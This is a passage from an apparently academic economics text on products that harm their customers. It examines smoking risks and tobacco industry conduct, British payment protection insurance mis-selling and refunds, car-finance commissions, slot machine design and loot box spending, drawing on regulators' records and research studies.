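The Surgeon General's 2014 report attributed more than 20 million American deaths since 1964 to smoking, including deaths from secondhand smoke. Doll and colleagues followed male British doctors for fifty years and reported in 2004 that lifelong smokers died about ten years earlier than doctors who had never smoked.

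Smokers' own judgement supports the same conclusion. In a 2004 paper, Fong and colleagues reported that about 90% of the smokers they surveyed in the United States, Canada, Britain and Australia said they would not have started if they had their lives over again. That question comes close to the definition of long-run interest, although regret is easy to express and the sample did not include people who had happily given up.

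### Did smokers know the risk?

The strongest objection to treating these smokers as victims came from the economist W. Kip Viscusi. In *Do Smokers Underestimate Risks?* (1990), he analysed a 1985 survey that asked Americans how many of every 100 smokers would get lung cancer because they smoked. The average answer was 43, or about 37 among smokers. Viscusi put the true figure between 5 and 10. If smokers overestimated the danger, they could hardly have smoked because the companies' denials led them to underestimate it. Together with the theory of rational addiction, which holds that addicts foresee and accept their addiction, Viscusi's result would mean that most smokers got what they wanted.

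Cigarette companies had denied for years that their products were dangerous, but in the 1980s their lawyers began to argue that the danger was common knowledge, so smokers had accepted it, as *Tobacco Litigation, E-Cigarettes, and the Cigarette Endgame* describes. In 1988 a New Jersey jury became the first to find for a smoker's family, after seeing internal documents about what the industry had hidden.

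Viscusi's survey leaves out the other diseases that smoking causes and people's beliefs about their own risk. A person can overestimate the risk of lung cancer and still underestimate the chance of dying from heart disease or emphysema. People may also believe that 37 smokers in 100 will get cancer without expecting to be one of them.

People who know that smoking is deadly may still underestimate how hard it will be to stop. Gruber and Kőszegi, whose model of present-biased smokers appeared in the previous section, cite a survey that followed American high school students. Among final-year students who smoked, 56% said they would not be smoking in five years, but only 31% of that group had quit by then. Among those who smoked more than a pack a day, 74% of the ones who expected to quit were smoking five years later, compared with 72% of the ones who expected to continue.

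A seventeen-year-old who makes this mistake can know the risks of forty years of smoking and think that they do not apply to him. Nearly nine in ten adult daily smokers first tried a cigarette by the age of 18, so this mistake could affect most of the market. Viscusi could reply that more than half of Americans who ever smoked have quit, which shows that addiction is not always permanent. But many of them quit only after years of smoking and several failed attempts, and a smoker who quits twenty years later than he expected can die from the extra years of smoking.

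Young people also mattered to the companies' income. California Healthline's *Federal Judge Rules Against Tobacco Companies* quotes Kessler describing them as the industry's "replacement smokers". The government calculated that the companies had earned at least $289 billion from people who became addicted when young, and asked the court to take that money away. The appeals court ruled that the law did not allow this remedy, so the companies did not have to pay that amount. It also did not review the findings on marketing to youth, because its decision did not depend on them.

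### The tar contest and the safer cigarette

Cigarettes less clearly pass the fourth test for a precedent, that rivals were free to offer something better. The 1953 agreement discouraged companies from competing on health, and in 1955 the FTC discouraged it too, issuing guides that barred references to the throat or lungs and barred claims of low tar or nicotine without scientific proof. Companies kept advertising tar numbers anyway, according to Peeler's *A Historical Overview*, but had no standard test to base them on.

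The economist John Calfee argued in *The Ghost of Cigarette Advertising Past* (1997, first published in 1986) that these rules had stopped a market from correcting itself. In the late 1950s, medical experts began to claim that less tar would mean less lung cancer, and companies raced to reduce it. Tar and nicotine fell by nearly 40% between mid-1957 and the end of 1959. Calfee estimated that this race accounted for about half of all the improvement in cigarettes since 1957, according to CNNMoney's *Joe Camel* (1997). In 1960 the FTC decided that claims about tar were implied claims about health, and the race ended.

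Calfee also suggested why the industry as a whole might welcome such limits. A company that advertises a milder smoke takes customers from its rivals but also reminds every smoker that smoking irritates the throat, so each company gains from making health claims even though the companies lose collectively. An FTC rule could therefore help them keep the kind of promise they had made to one another in 1953.

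The contest is good evidence that companies will change a product quickly when customers want the change and sellers can advertise it. It is weaker evidence that smokers' health improved. Nicotine fell along with tar, which gave smokers a reason to puff harder, and the 40% figure came from a machine. *Illusion of filtration* notes that the studies linking filters to lower cancer risk did not adjust for other differences between cigarettes, such as the amount of tobacco in them.

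Cigarette advertising spending in selected media rose from $55 million in 1952 to about $150 million in 1959, according to an industry memorandum quoted by the National Cancer Institute (2001), and much of it promoted filters.

Events after 1966 count against Calfee's argument. That year the FTC allowed companies to state their tar and nicotine figures as measured by a standard machine test. Companies were again free to compete on tar, and measured tar kept falling for decades. By 2005 low-tar brands made up more than 80% of American sales. Customers had asked for less tar, but they had no way to check how much reached their lungs. Companies responded by lowering the machine readings, which was cheaper to do with ventilation holes than by making a safer cigarette.

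Liggett, a small and struggling manufacturer, made a less dangerous cigarette but abandoned it in about 1979. The company had spent more than twenty years on a catalyst of palladium and magnesium nitrate that was meant to destroy cancer-causing compounds in smoke. Tar from the resulting cigarette, known as XA, did not cause cancerous tumours when researchers painted it on the skin of mice. According to testimony by Liggett's former assistant research director, summarised in SourceWatch's *James D. Mold*, the company feared that selling XA would amount to an admission about the cigarettes it already sold.

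In the model by Heidhues and colleagues, a small company with little business to lose should be the one to break with the rest of the industry. However, their model leaves out liability for past sales, and a safer cigarette would have given every existing customer evidence to use in court. Reynolds had a similar problem in the late 1980s with Premier, another new kind of cigarette. SourceWatch's *Project XA* reports that Reynolds told the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) it would make no health claims for Premier, because calling one cigarette safer would be an indictment of the others.

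Pressure from rivals may also have played a part. Liggett's former lawyer Lawrence Meyer testified in 1998 that a lawyer for Brown & Williamson had warned of consequences if Liggett went ahead. But according to *Ex-Tobacco Lawyer Testifies For State About Research*, a news report reposted by the Media Awareness Project, Meyer had heard this from a colleague who died in 1985, and he seemed unsure whether to call it a threat. The Los Angeles Times (1998) reported that the manufacturers denied suppressing safer products. Kessler later held that the government had failed to prove that the companies deliberately kept feasible, less hazardous designs off the market. A mouse-skin test also does not establish that XA would have saved smokers' lives.

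### The settlement and the limits on nicotine

In November 1998 the largest manufacturers signed the Master Settlement Agreement with 46 states, which had sued to recover the cost of treating sick smokers. Four other states had settled separately. The companies accepted limits on advertising and agreed to make yearly payments indefinitely, which officials expected to total about $206 billion over the first 25 years.

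That averages $8.2 billion a year. Americans bought roughly 23 billion packs in 1998, so the cost comes to about 36 cents a pack, or a sixth of the average retail price. On the day of the signing, Philip Morris and Reynolds raised their wholesale prices by 45 cents. The actual payments vary with inflation and the number of cigarettes sold, but the comparison suggests smokers bore most of the cost. Companies can pass on such a charge because many addicted customers keep buying at a higher price.

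The business has remained profitable as it has shrunk. In 2024 Altria, the parent of Philip Morris USA, shipped about 69 billion cigarettes in the United States, roughly 10% fewer than in 2023. Its operating profit from smoked products was still more than $10 billion, or roughly $3 a pack.

Kessler's order that the companies tell the public the truth took much longer to carry out than the price rise. After years of appeals, the corrective advertisements ran in newspapers and on television in 2017 and 2018. Signs in about 200,000 shops followed from October 2023 to June 2025, according to the American Lung Association's *The Gavel that Unraveled the Tobacco Industry*.

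Since 2009 the FDA has had the power to reduce the nicotine in cigarettes, though not to zero. In January 2025 it proposed a maximum of 0.7 milligrams per gram of tobacco, a cut of more than 90% for a typical brand, to take effect two years after a final rule. Smokers would find it much harder to make up for the lost nicotine, because the limit applies to the nicotine in the tobacco and not to a machine's measurement of the smoke. The agency estimated that nearly 13 million additional smokers would quit within a year of the limit taking effect. If that estimate is even roughly right, a large part of the companies' remaining sales depends on a nicotine dose they chose and could have lowered.

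## Payment protection insurance and the records of regulators

Payment protection insurance (PPI) covered a borrower's loan repayments if an accident, illness or unemployment stopped them from earning, and many policies also paid out on death. British lenders sold it with personal loans, credit cards and mortgages, usually in the same conversation as the loan. Unlike cigarettes, PPI was not addictive, and most buyers lost only money. Their losses are easier to add up than the harm from smoking, because regulators studied the market for years and then counted the refunds.

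### How lenders sold it

According to the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates British lenders' treatment of customers, sellers offered PPI too widely, often to people who did not need it, and took unfair amounts of commission. Some buyers could never have claimed, because policies commonly excluded the self-employed and people with existing medical conditions, and sales staff often failed to check whether these exclusions applied. The consumer group Which? estimated that up to two million loan customers might hold a policy they could not claim on (Pinsent Masons, *Regulator attacks payment protection insurance sales*, 2008).

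Many personal loans came with a *single premium*. The lender charged for several years' cover at the start and added the price to the loan, so the borrower paid interest on it. The Independent reported in 2008 that PPI could add £3,000 to a £7,500 loan. Here is that loan over five years, at an assumed interest rate of 0.75% a month:

| | Loan alone | Loan with a £3,000 single premium |
|---|---|---|
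| Amount borrowed | £7,500 | £10,500 |
| Monthly repayment | £155.69 | £217.96 |
| Total repaid | £9,341 | £13,078 |

The cover costs £3,737 once interest is included. Claims usually paid out for twelve months at most, so a borrower who lost her job and claimed for the full year would receive about £2,616, over £1,100 less than she paid. She would come out ahead only if she claimed again later, or if she died and the policy cleared the debt. If she had saved the extra £62 a month instead, she would have had enough after two and a half years to cover a year's repayments on the smaller loan.

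Repaying the loan early was expensive too. After two years she would still owe £1,958 of the premium. If she repaid the loan then and the insurer refunded only £1,100, she would have to pay the remaining £858 herself for cover that had ended. With a monthly premium, she could have stopped paying when she repaid the loan.

This example is at the expensive end. The average premium on personal-loan PPI was £30.50 a month, according to the Competition Commission's *Payment protection insurance market investigation* (2010). At that price, five years' cover would cost £1,830, and a year-long claim on the £7,500 loan would roughly recover that cost.

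### What the Competition Commission found

The Competition Commission, then one of the UK's competition regulators, investigated PPI from 2007 to 2009. It found that sellers paid out only 14% of premiums in claims, compared with 54% for home insurance, The Independent reported. The Office of Fair Trading, which had referred the market to the Commission, had put the figure at 19% in an earlier inquiry, compared with 74% for motor insurance, according to NS Insurance.

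The figures came from years of fairly low unemployment, and insurance against losing a job should pay out more in a recession. According to Pinsent Masons, the insurance industry replied in 2008 that unemployment claims had risen by 69% in twelve months. Even if every kind of claim had risen by that much, the 14% would have become about 24%, less than half the figure for home insurance.

Most of the profit went to the lenders. According to Retail Banker International, the Commission estimated that in 2006 the twelve largest sellers made £1.4 billion more than their cost of capital on £3.5 billion of premiums, a return on equity of 490%. The percentage is high partly because a bank needs little capital to sell an insurer's policy. The £1.4 billion is more informative, because it means 40p of every pound of premium was excess profit. The Commission found no competition problem among the insurers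 that underwrote the policies.

Some of this profit went back to borrowers. The Competition Commission concluded in its *PPI provisional findings* (2008) that expensive PPI was subsidising the interest rates on some lenders' personal loans, but it found no strong evidence of this for mortgages or credit cards. Borrowers who turned down the insurance therefore got a cheaper loan at the expense of those who bought it.

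### Why honest sellers did not win customers

Independent insurers could sell PPI directly to other companies' borrowers, and some did, but the Commission found that they had "struggled to get a foothold". Few people looked for them. Only 12% of those who bought PPI with a personal loan had compared policies, and 73% of the rest believed they could buy it only from their lender, according to Professional Adviser's *PPI study highlights fresh TCF concern*. Some also thought taking the insurance would improve their chances of getting the loan.

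The lender had what the Commission called a point-of-sale advantage. It knew who was borrowing and when, and could offer the insurance while the borrower was thinking about repayments. An independent insurer had to find the same borrower by advertising, generally after she had already bought a policy. It also did not know credit card customers' balances, so it could not offer them equivalent cover.

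An honest lender faced a different obstacle, because borrowers compared loans by their interest rates. A bank that stopped overcharging for PPI would have lost the income that kept its rate low, and would have looked more expensive than its rivals, like the honest hotel in the shrouding model. PPI differs from the hotel case because independent insurers stood to gain by educating borrowers. A borrower who understood the prices could take the bank's subsidised loan and buy her insurance elsewhere, but the independent insurers had no cheap way to reach borrowers.

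Banks could sell insurance separately from loans when they expected rules to require it. Barclays launched a new income insurance product in November 2009, after the Competition Commission had decided to ban selling PPI at the point of sale. Within a year Barclays was selling between 5,000 and 10,000 policies a month, mostly to people who had not borrowed from it. The Commission attributed such new products at least partly to the coming rules.

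### From the first warnings to the refunds

Citizens Advice, a charity that helps people with debt and other problems, collected complaints about PPI from its local offices between January 2004 and April 2005, according to CMS's *Criticism of the payment protection insurance market*. Citizens Advice's *Protection racket* calculated that some borrowers could spend £85 on premiums in a year to reduce their debt by £12. In 2005 the charity made a "super-complaint", which obliges the authorities to respond to a consumer body's concerns about a market. The Office of Fair Trading studied the market and referred it to the Competition Commission in February 2007.

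The Financial Services Authority (FSA), the FCA's predecessor, fined individual firms. Life Insurance International reported that GE Capital Bank paid £610,000 in 2007 and HFC Bank, part of HSBC, paid £1.085 million in 2008. By the Commission's figures, the twelve largest sellers each made an average excess profit of about £320,000 a day, so HFC's fine equalled less than four days of profit at that average.

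The Competition Commission's *PPI* (2009), a summary of its final report, estimated that over 12 million policies were in force. In January 2009 the Commission decided to ban single premiums and to make lenders wait seven days after a loan before selling PPI to the borrower, although she could request it herself after 24 hours. Five banks stopped selling single-premium policies that month, and the FSA asked the rest to stop selling them with unsecured loans by the end of May.

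Barclays challenged the ban on selling PPI with a loan. In *Barclays Bank plc* (2009), the Competition Appeal Tribunal sent that part of the decision back to the Competition Commission because the Commission had not weighed the inconvenience to customers. The Commission did so and reached the same conclusion for most kinds of PPI in October 2010. It issued its order in 2011, about six years after the super-complaint. The CMA, the Commission's successor, revoked the order in November 2026, according to its *PPI Market Investigation Order 2011 (as varied in 2018)*.

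None of this repaid past customers. In August 2010 the FSA issued rules on how firms should handle old complaints. The British Bankers' Association challenged the rules in court, arguing that the FSA was judging old sales by broad principles of fairness even though firms had followed the specific rules of the time. The High Court rejected the challenge in April 2011. Within weeks Lloyds, the largest seller, broke with the other banks and set aside £3.2 billion for compensation, and the association decided not to appeal.

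A second ground for refunds came from the case of Susan Plevin, who had borrowed £34,000 and paid a single premium of £5,780. Nobody told her that 71.8% of the premium was commission. In November 2014 the Supreme Court ruled in *Plevin v Paragon Personal Finance* that the lender's failure to disclose this made its relationship with her unfair. The FCA later told firms to presume that undisclosed commission above 50% of the premium was unfair and to refund the excess. On a premium like Mrs Plevin's, the refund would be about £1,260 before interest.

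The FCA set a final deadline of 29 August 2019 for complaints about older sales and advertised it for two years. By April 2021 customers had received more than £38.3 billion, according to the FCA's *PPI complaints*.

### Whether the refunds outweighed the profits

The refunds were about 27 times the excess profit that the twelve largest lenders made in 2006. They were so large because firms usually returned the whole premium, including the part paid to insurers and brokers, along with any interest the borrower had paid on it and a further 8% a year. The comparison also somewhat overstates the ratio because it excludes smaller sellers' profits.

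But the lenders received the profits years before they paid the refunds. Suppose they earned £1.4 billion a year for fifteen years and then repaid £38.3 billion in equal parts over the next eight. With a yearly discount factor of 0.9, as in the earlier example of hidden harm, the profits were worth £11.1 billion at the start and the refunds only £5.6 billion. With a factor of 0.95, each was worth about £15 billion. A lender that foresaw all the refunds could therefore have sold the insurance without expecting a loss.

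The calculation assumes fifteen years of steady profit and leaves out the cost of handling complaints and the damage to the banks' reputation. It shows how much a long delay weakens even a very large penalty, but not that any bank made such a plan.

Customers and investors did not end the practice by themselves. The Commission thought bad publicity had probably contributed to falling sales and to some sellers' decisions to leave the market, but by then regulators had been investigating PPI for several years. When Lloyds suspended sales in July 2010, it said its products would no longer be profitable because of the regulators' interventions.

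### Financial advisers who kept working

PPI was one product in one country, so its history cannot show how often financial firms get away with mistreating customers. *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2019) uses the public employment and disciplinary records of essentially every financial adviser registered in the United States between 2005 and 2015. It counts an adviser as having committed misconduct if, for example, a customer won or settled a dispute, or a regulator imposed a penalty.

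About 7% of advisers had a record of misconduct, and at some of the largest firms the share was more than 15%. Roughly a third of advisers with a record were repeat offenders, and those with a record were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct. Customers could have searched the records online for free before handing over any savings.

About half of advisers lost their jobs after misconduct, but 44% of those who did found another job in the industry within a year. About 72 of every 100 advisers caught were therefore still in the industry a year later. The new employers tended to pay less and to have more offenders on staff already.

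Misconduct was more common at firms that served ordinary households, and in counties with more elderly people, less education and higher incomes. Egan and colleagues suggest that some firms specialise in customers who do not check records, while others use a clean record to attract those who do. If so, reputation discourages misconduct in only part of the market. Counting settlements may overstate misconduct, since a firm may pay to end a weak case, but the figures also omit misconduct that went undetected.

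### Commissions on car loans

Britain's car-finance market had a similar problem with hidden commission. Dealers arranged loans for buyers. Under a *discretionary commission arrangement*, the lender let the dealer choose the interest rate within a range and paid more commission for a higher rate. On a £10,000 loan over four years, raising the rate from 6% to 10% would cost the buyer about £900 more, and she would have no reason to suspect that the dealer gained from the higher rate.

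The FCA banned these arrangements in 2021, two years before its broader Consumer Duty took effect. Lenders had kept using them for a decade after the banks lost their court case over PPI. Some of the same companies are involved, including Lloyds, which has set aside £2 billion for car-finance claims, according to City AM's *Motor finance compensation scheme hanging by a thread amid legal row*.

On 1 August 2025 the Supreme Court decided three linked cases, mostly in the lenders' favour. It held that a car dealer does not owe a buyer the undivided loyalty that a solicitor owes a client. But one buyer, Marcus Johnson, won under the same law of unfair relationships as Mrs Plevin. His dealer's undisclosed commission was a quarter of the sum he borrowed and 55% of the total cost of the credit.

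The FCA then designed an industry-wide compensation scheme for loans made between April 2007 and November 2024. Its *Motor finance redress scheme* (2026) put the total cost to firms at £9.1 billion. It estimated that 12.1 million agreements would qualify and that customers would receive £7.5 billion if three-quarters of those eligible took part. The average payment would be about £830 per agreement. Auto Express' *Car finance scandal* reports that roughly 44% of the agreements made in that period qualify.

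By late November 2026, most of that money had not been paid. Three lenders (the finance arms of Volkswagen, Mercedes-Benz and Crédit Agricole) and a consumer group, Consumer Voice, had challenged the scheme. The Upper Tribunal suspended parts of the scheme in July and will hear the challenges between 16 February and 3 March 2027, according to The Legal 500's *Motor Finance Update* (2026). Meanwhile, Barclays Partner Finance has said it will make settlement offers to some customers.

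LBC's *FCA accused of prioritising lenders over consumers in car finance redress scheme* reported that Consumer Voice argues the scheme is too cheap for lenders. One of its complaints is that the minimum interest on compensation is 3%, which is less than most of these customers paid to borrow. The FCA replies that its scheme is fair to consumers and the quickest way to pay them.

Car finance is weaker evidence than PPI that markets sustain harmful products. Most car buyers wanted the car and needed a loan to pay for it, so the harm to them was an inflated price, whereas PPI buyers who could never claim got nothing for their money.

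### What regulators' records miss

Firms had received more than 32.4 million complaints about PPI by the time of the FCA's *Payment protection insurance complaints deadline* report in 2020. Many came from people who had never had a policy. Of five million complaints that did involve one, firms upheld 87%, according to MPA's *FCA*. This figure can't be taken as the share of all buyers whom lenders treated badly, because people who were content had little reason to complain. Uphold rates also depend on which body decides the complaint. Reuters' *Loan insurance complaints in Britain jumped in late 2019* reported that the Financial Ombudsman Service, which hears cases that firms have not settled to the customer's satisfaction, upheld only 17% of its PPI complaints in the last three months of 2019.

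Satisfied buyers included people who claimed and received their money, and others who never claimed but worried less. In the Commission's survey, between 50% and 60% of customers, depending on the product, would have found it less convenient to buy PPI separately from the loan, while 30% to 36% preferred a gap between the two. Personal-loan customers who wanted to buy at once valued this at £9 a month compared with calling back a day later. Those who preferred a gap would have paid £25.20 a month more to buy a week later, though the Commission thought both figures were probably too high. The preference for buying at once suggests that many customers wanted some cover, though it does not show that the policy was good value.

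Harm could also go unnoticed. The FCA reported that in the last fourteen months of its campaign, firms received 46.7 million enquiries from people checking whether they had ever bought PPI. Many people checked with several firms, so the number of individuals was smaller. Even so, a product that so many people could not remember buying would produce few complaints without a campaign to prompt them.

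Finally, regulators and courts count only what they regard as wrong at the time, and their view can change. In 2011 the Court of Appeal refused compensation to a couple named Harrison because their lender had broken none of the FSA's rules, even though 87% of their PPI premium had gone on commission. In 2014 the Supreme Court said in *Plevin* that the Harrisons' case had been wrongly decided. Until then, a borrower who understood her policy and qualified to claim on it did not count as a victim of mis-selling, even if most of her premium went on undisclosed commission.

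## Gambling machines, loot boxes and data on what players spend

Unlike the many British borrowers who could not remember buying PPI, people who play slot machines know that they are gambling, and many come back every week. Most enjoy the evening and lose sums they can afford, but a minority lose far more. To judge whether such a product serves its users' long-run interests, we need to know how much of its income comes from that minority. Researchers can estimate this from surveys, bank records and data on purchases in video games.

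### Time on device

*Digital Gambling* (Schüll, 2005) draws on an anthropologist's fieldwork in Las Vegas, including interviews with machine designers and gamblers. Companies wanted to maximise both how long a player stayed at a machine, known as "time on device", and how many bets she made in that time. Replacing the handle with a button raised the pace from about 300 games an hour to 600, and experienced players reached 900. Machines that accepted banknotes and turned them into credits removed the pauses for feeding in coins. One manufacturer's video poker game measured how quickly a player pressed the buttons and dealt the cards faster to quick players.

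Designers did not always know in advance what would keep people playing. Silicon Gaming set out to make the most entertaining slot machines and added animated bonus scenes that ran when a player won a prize. Its heaviest players found the scenes annoying because they interrupted play, so the company shortened them. One of its staff told Schüll that such players "don't really want to be entertained" but want to be completely absorbed.

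Gamblers described the same state, which they called the "zone". One woman said she would rather spend two hours losing a jackpot than stop to collect it. The designers were therefore giving heavy players what they wanted at the time, but the players often felt differently later. The *Gambling Inquiry Report* (2010) by the Productivity Commission, the Australian government's economic advisory body, describes periodic regret and lack of control as common among regular machine gamblers.

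Schüll's interviews are good evidence of why designers chose particular features, but she quotes people who sat at machines for many hours at a stretch, and the interviews cannot show how many customers played this way. According to Michigan Public (2026), her research also traces major design features of social media to the gambling industry.

### Near misses and losses that sound like wins

If a slot machine has three mechanical reels, each with 22 equally likely positions and one jackpot symbol, the jackpot comes up on average once in 22 × 22 × 22 = 10,648 spins. In 1984 the inventor Inge Telnaes patented a machine in which a computer chip picks the result and the reels only display it. For each reel, the chip might draw from 64 numbers, known as a *virtual reel*, with several numbers linked to some positions and only one to others. If the jackpot symbol has a single number on each reel,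 the odds of a jackpot fall to 1 in 262,144, although the player still sees reels with 22 positions.

A virtual reel can also produce *near misses*. If the jackpot symbol has one number and the blanks directly above and below it have five each, the symbol stops just off the winning line ten times as often as on it. If all positions were equally likely, it would stop just off the line only twice as often as on it. A player may think she almost won, although the chip drew a losing number like any other.

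*The Effect of Losses Disguised as Wins and Near Misses*, a systematic review, reports that 10 of 11 studies linked near misses to large skin conductance responses, a sign of arousal. It is less clear whether this arousal makes people play longer. Pisklak, Yong and Spetch (2020) tested for such an effect in pigeons and people and did not find one.

The evidence that players misread their results is stronger for another feature of modern machines, the option to bet on many lines at once. If a player bets one credit on each of 20 lines and gets 8 credits back, she has lost 12 credits, but the machine plays a winning sound and flashes the line that paid. Researchers call this a *loss disguised as a win*.

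Suppose 100 such spins include 12 real wins, 18 disguised losses of this kind and 70 spins that pay nothing. The player hears the winning sound 30 times but comes out ahead only 12 times. If the real wins return 1,656 credits in total, she gets back 1,800 of the 2,000 she bet.

The proportions are invented, but *Losses Disguised as Wins Affect Game Selection on Multiline Slots* confirms that people who bet on the maximum number of lines, as players tend to, get more disguised losses than real wins. It cites an experiment by Dixon and colleagues in which novices had equally strong skin responses to both. Designers knew about the effect. One told Schüll that players feel they are winning all the time while "putting 25 in and winning 15 back", and another said that "positive reinforcement hides loss".

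Designers can also make disguised losses, where the payout is smaller than the bet, seem less like wins. Scarfe, Stange and Dixon (2020), in *Measuring Gamblers’ Behaviour*, had people play a realistic simulator in which disguised losses came with either the usual cheerful sound or a negative sound that also accompanied ordinary losses. Players usually pause longer after a win before they spin again. With the negative sound, their pauses after disguised losses were more like those after ordinary losses, and they gave lower estimates of how often they had won. Britain's Gambling Commission has prohibited online slot games from celebrating disguised losses since October 2021.

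### What an hour of play costs

A player's expected loss per hour is

spins per hour × stake per spin × house edge,

where the house edge is the average share of each bet that the machine keeps. The Productivity Commission gives the example of a "one cent" machine that keeps 10%. A recreational player who bets 45 cents a spin and presses the button 11 times a minute makes 660 spins an hour, so she can expect to lose 660 × $0.45 × 0.1, or about $30. On the same machine, someone who bets $10 every three seconds can expect to lose 1,200 × $10 × 0.1 = $1,200 an hour.

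A player who puts $20 into a machine with a 10% edge usually loses more than $2, because she bets her winnings again. On average, her $20 pays for $200 of bets before it runs out, which takes about 40 minutes at 45 cents a spin.

Few players can work out the hourly price of play from what the machine displays, which makes that price a shrouded attribute. The Productivity Commission recommended that machines display it. Over half of Australian machine players believed that machines run "hot" or "cold". When the Australian Bureau of Statistics asked people what they had lost on machines, their answers added up to about 3% of the true total.

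### Who supplies the revenue

The Productivity Commission's *Gambling* (2010), a summary of the same inquiry, estimated that about 600,000 Australians, or 4% of adults, played machines at least weekly. Around 15% of them, or 95,000 people, were "problem gamblers", defined as scoring 8 or more out of 27 on a questionnaire that asks, for example, how often a person has bet more than they could afford or gone back to win back losses. Problem gamblers accounted for about 40% of the money lost on machines, though the inquiry's estimates ranged from 22% to 60%.

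These estimates rely heavily on what gamblers say about themselves, and the figures are hard to reconcile. Australians lost just over $19 billion on all gambling in 2008–09, including about $11.8 billion (62%) on machines. If 95,000 problem gamblers accounted for 40% of the machine losses, each lost roughly $50,000 that year. Someone who plays at high stakes could lose that much, but it is very high for an average. Either the surveys missed many problem gamblers, or their share of losses was lower than 40%. Even a 22% share would mean an average loss of about $27,000.

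Other estimates of the share are also large, though they measure slightly different things. In its first inquiry, in 1999, the Productivity Commission estimated that problem gamblers accounted for about a third of all gambling losses. They each lost around $12,000 a year, compared with less than $650 for other gamblers. In Britain, a House of Lords committee reported in 2020 that 60% of the gambling industry's profits came from the 5% of gamblers who had a problem or were at risk of one.

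The gambling industry replies that most players enjoy gambling and can afford it, and that individuals are mainly responsible for their own gambling. The Productivity Commission agreed that most gamblers enjoy it without harm, and valued their enjoyment at many billions of dollars. One submission to the inquiry objected that nobody had shown that machines cause problem gambling, and pointed out that most heavy gamblers in 1999 were not problem gamblers.

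This reply is good evidence against a ban, which would take away a pastime that most customers would choose again, but it does not explain why sellers kept the features that hurt the others. According to the summary of the 2010 inquiry, any effective protection would inevitably reduce the industry's revenue, because problem gamblers lose so much. A venue that installed slower machines could expect to lose some of its highest-spending customers to nearby competitors. State governments had a similar conflict of interest, since gambling supplied about 10% of their own tax revenue.

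### Evidence from bank accounts

Bank records show what gamblers spend without relying on their own reports. For *The association between gambling and financial, social, and health outcomes* (2021), Muggleton, Parpart and colleagues analysed anonymous records from Lloyds Banking Group, where some of them worked. Their first sample was about 102,000 customers who were active throughout 2018, of whom 43% made at least one electronic gambling payment. The median gambler spent £125 that year, but the mean was £1,345 because a few people spent far more than the rest. The top 1% of gamblers spent more than 58% of their income on gambling.

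Muggleton and colleagues found that, after allowing for age, sex and income, people whose gambling made up an extra ten percentage points of their monthly spending were about 50% more likely to take out a payday loan and almost twice as likely to miss a mortgage payment. The absolute differences can be small. The rate of payday borrowing, for example, rose from 0.97% to 1.47%.

The second sample was 6.5 million people who were customers in 2013, and the researchers tracked them until 2019. Among 44-year-old women who did not gamble, 50 in 10,000 died within five years, compared with 69 in 10,000 among those for whom gambling made up 30% of their spending.

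People also took up heavy gambling faster than they gave it up. Of about 2,200 people who spent over a tenth of their money on gambling in the spring of 2015, 6.9% had not gambled at all six months earlier, and 4.6% had stopped six months later.

None of this proves that gambling caused the debts or the deaths. People who are depressed or short of money may gamble more, and an illness or a divorce could lead to both gambling and missed payments. Muggleton and colleagues measured financial outcomes a month after the gambling, so that a missed payment could not explain the earlier bets. But heavy gambling tends to persist, and an older problem might still explain both the gambling and the missed payments. The records also leave out gambling paid for in cash and combine machines with lotteries and sports betting.

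The Swedish study *Suicide and Mortality in Individuals with Gambling Disorder and Matched Case controls* compared about 3,600 people diagnosed with gambling disorder with twice as many others of the same age, sex and municipality. Among those with the diagnosis, 3.8% died, compared with 1.3% of the others. Once the researchers allowed for other differences between the groups, such as other illnesses, drug and alcohol problems and social position, gambling disorder was no longer significantly associated with death. That adjustment may remove some of gambling's own effect, because gambling can make people poor or lead them to drink.

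### Loot boxes

*Loot boxes are again linked to problem gambling* (Zendle and Cairns, 2019) defines loot boxes as video game items with randomised contents that players can buy with real money. In the shooting game Counter-Strike, a player buys a key for $2.49 to open a virtual case. Each case has about a 0.26% chance of containing the rarest kind of item, according to Mondaq's *New York Targets Valve's Loot Boxes As Illegal Gambling*. A player would therefore need an average of 385 keys, costing about $960, to get one.

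Some games publish odds that are hard to interpret. *Deceptively Framed Lotteries in Consumer Markets* (2025) reproduces a chart from the game Apex Legends that gives a 24.8% chance of an "epic or better" item. That figure includes a 7.4% chance of a "legendary" item, so the chance of getting an epic item and nothing better is 17.4%.

Several surveys have found that people with gambling problems spend more on loot boxes. *Video game loot boxes are linked to problem gambling* reports that people without a gambling problem spent an average of under $10, while problem gamblers averaged between $20 and $40. The severity of people's gambling problems statistically accounted for about 5.4% of the variation in their spending. The participants had chosen to answer questions about loot boxes, so Zendle and Cairns repeated the survey with 1,172 gamers who did not know its topic. They found almost the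 same association, 5.1%. *Adolescents and loot boxes* reports a stronger link among teenagers, about 12%.

Loot box revenue is as concentrated as gambling revenue. Xiao and colleagues cite an analysis in which the top 1% of spenders supplied 26.3% of loot box revenue. Close and colleagues (2021) pooled surveys of 7,767 buyers to test whether big spenders were wealthy people with an expensive hobby. The top 5% of spenders supplied about half the revenue, and spending rose with problem-gambling scores but not with income. Big spenders could also be traders, since players of some games can resell what they win.

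Researchers disagree about why loot box spending is linked to problem gambling. Loot boxes might lead players into problem gambling, or problem gamblers might find loot boxes especially attractive, or they might overspend on everything in video games. *Problem gamblers spend less money when loot boxes are removed* compared spending before and after the game Heroes of the Storm stopped selling loot boxes. Problem gamblers spent significantly less in the game after the change, which is evidence against general overspending. However, the result was no longer statistically significant in one analysis that corrected for the number of tests.

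The study could not distinguish between the first two explanations. Under both, the seller earns more from people with gambling problems because the prizes are random, but the product creates new problem gamblers only under the first.

### Limits on stakes

The effect of a stake limit depends on how fast people can still play. The table applies the formula for expected losses to a player who bets the maximum at top speed. The house edges for the British slot games are assumptions.

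| Machine | Spins per hour | House edge | Maximum stake | Expected loss per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australian machine, old limit | 1,200 | 10% | $10 | $1,200 |
| Australian machine, lower limit in some states | 1,200 | 10% | $5 | $600 |
| Australian machine, limit proposed in 2010 | 1,200 | 10% | $1 | $120 |
| British betting-shop roulette before April 2019 | 180 | 2.7% | £100 | £486 |
| British betting-shop roulette since then | 180 | 2.7% | £2 | £10 |
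| British betting-shop slot game | 1,440 | 10% | £2 | £288 |
| British online slot game since 2025, age 25 and over | 1,440 | 5% | £5 | £360 |
| British online slot game since 2025, age 18 to 24 | 1,440 | 5% | £2 | £144 |

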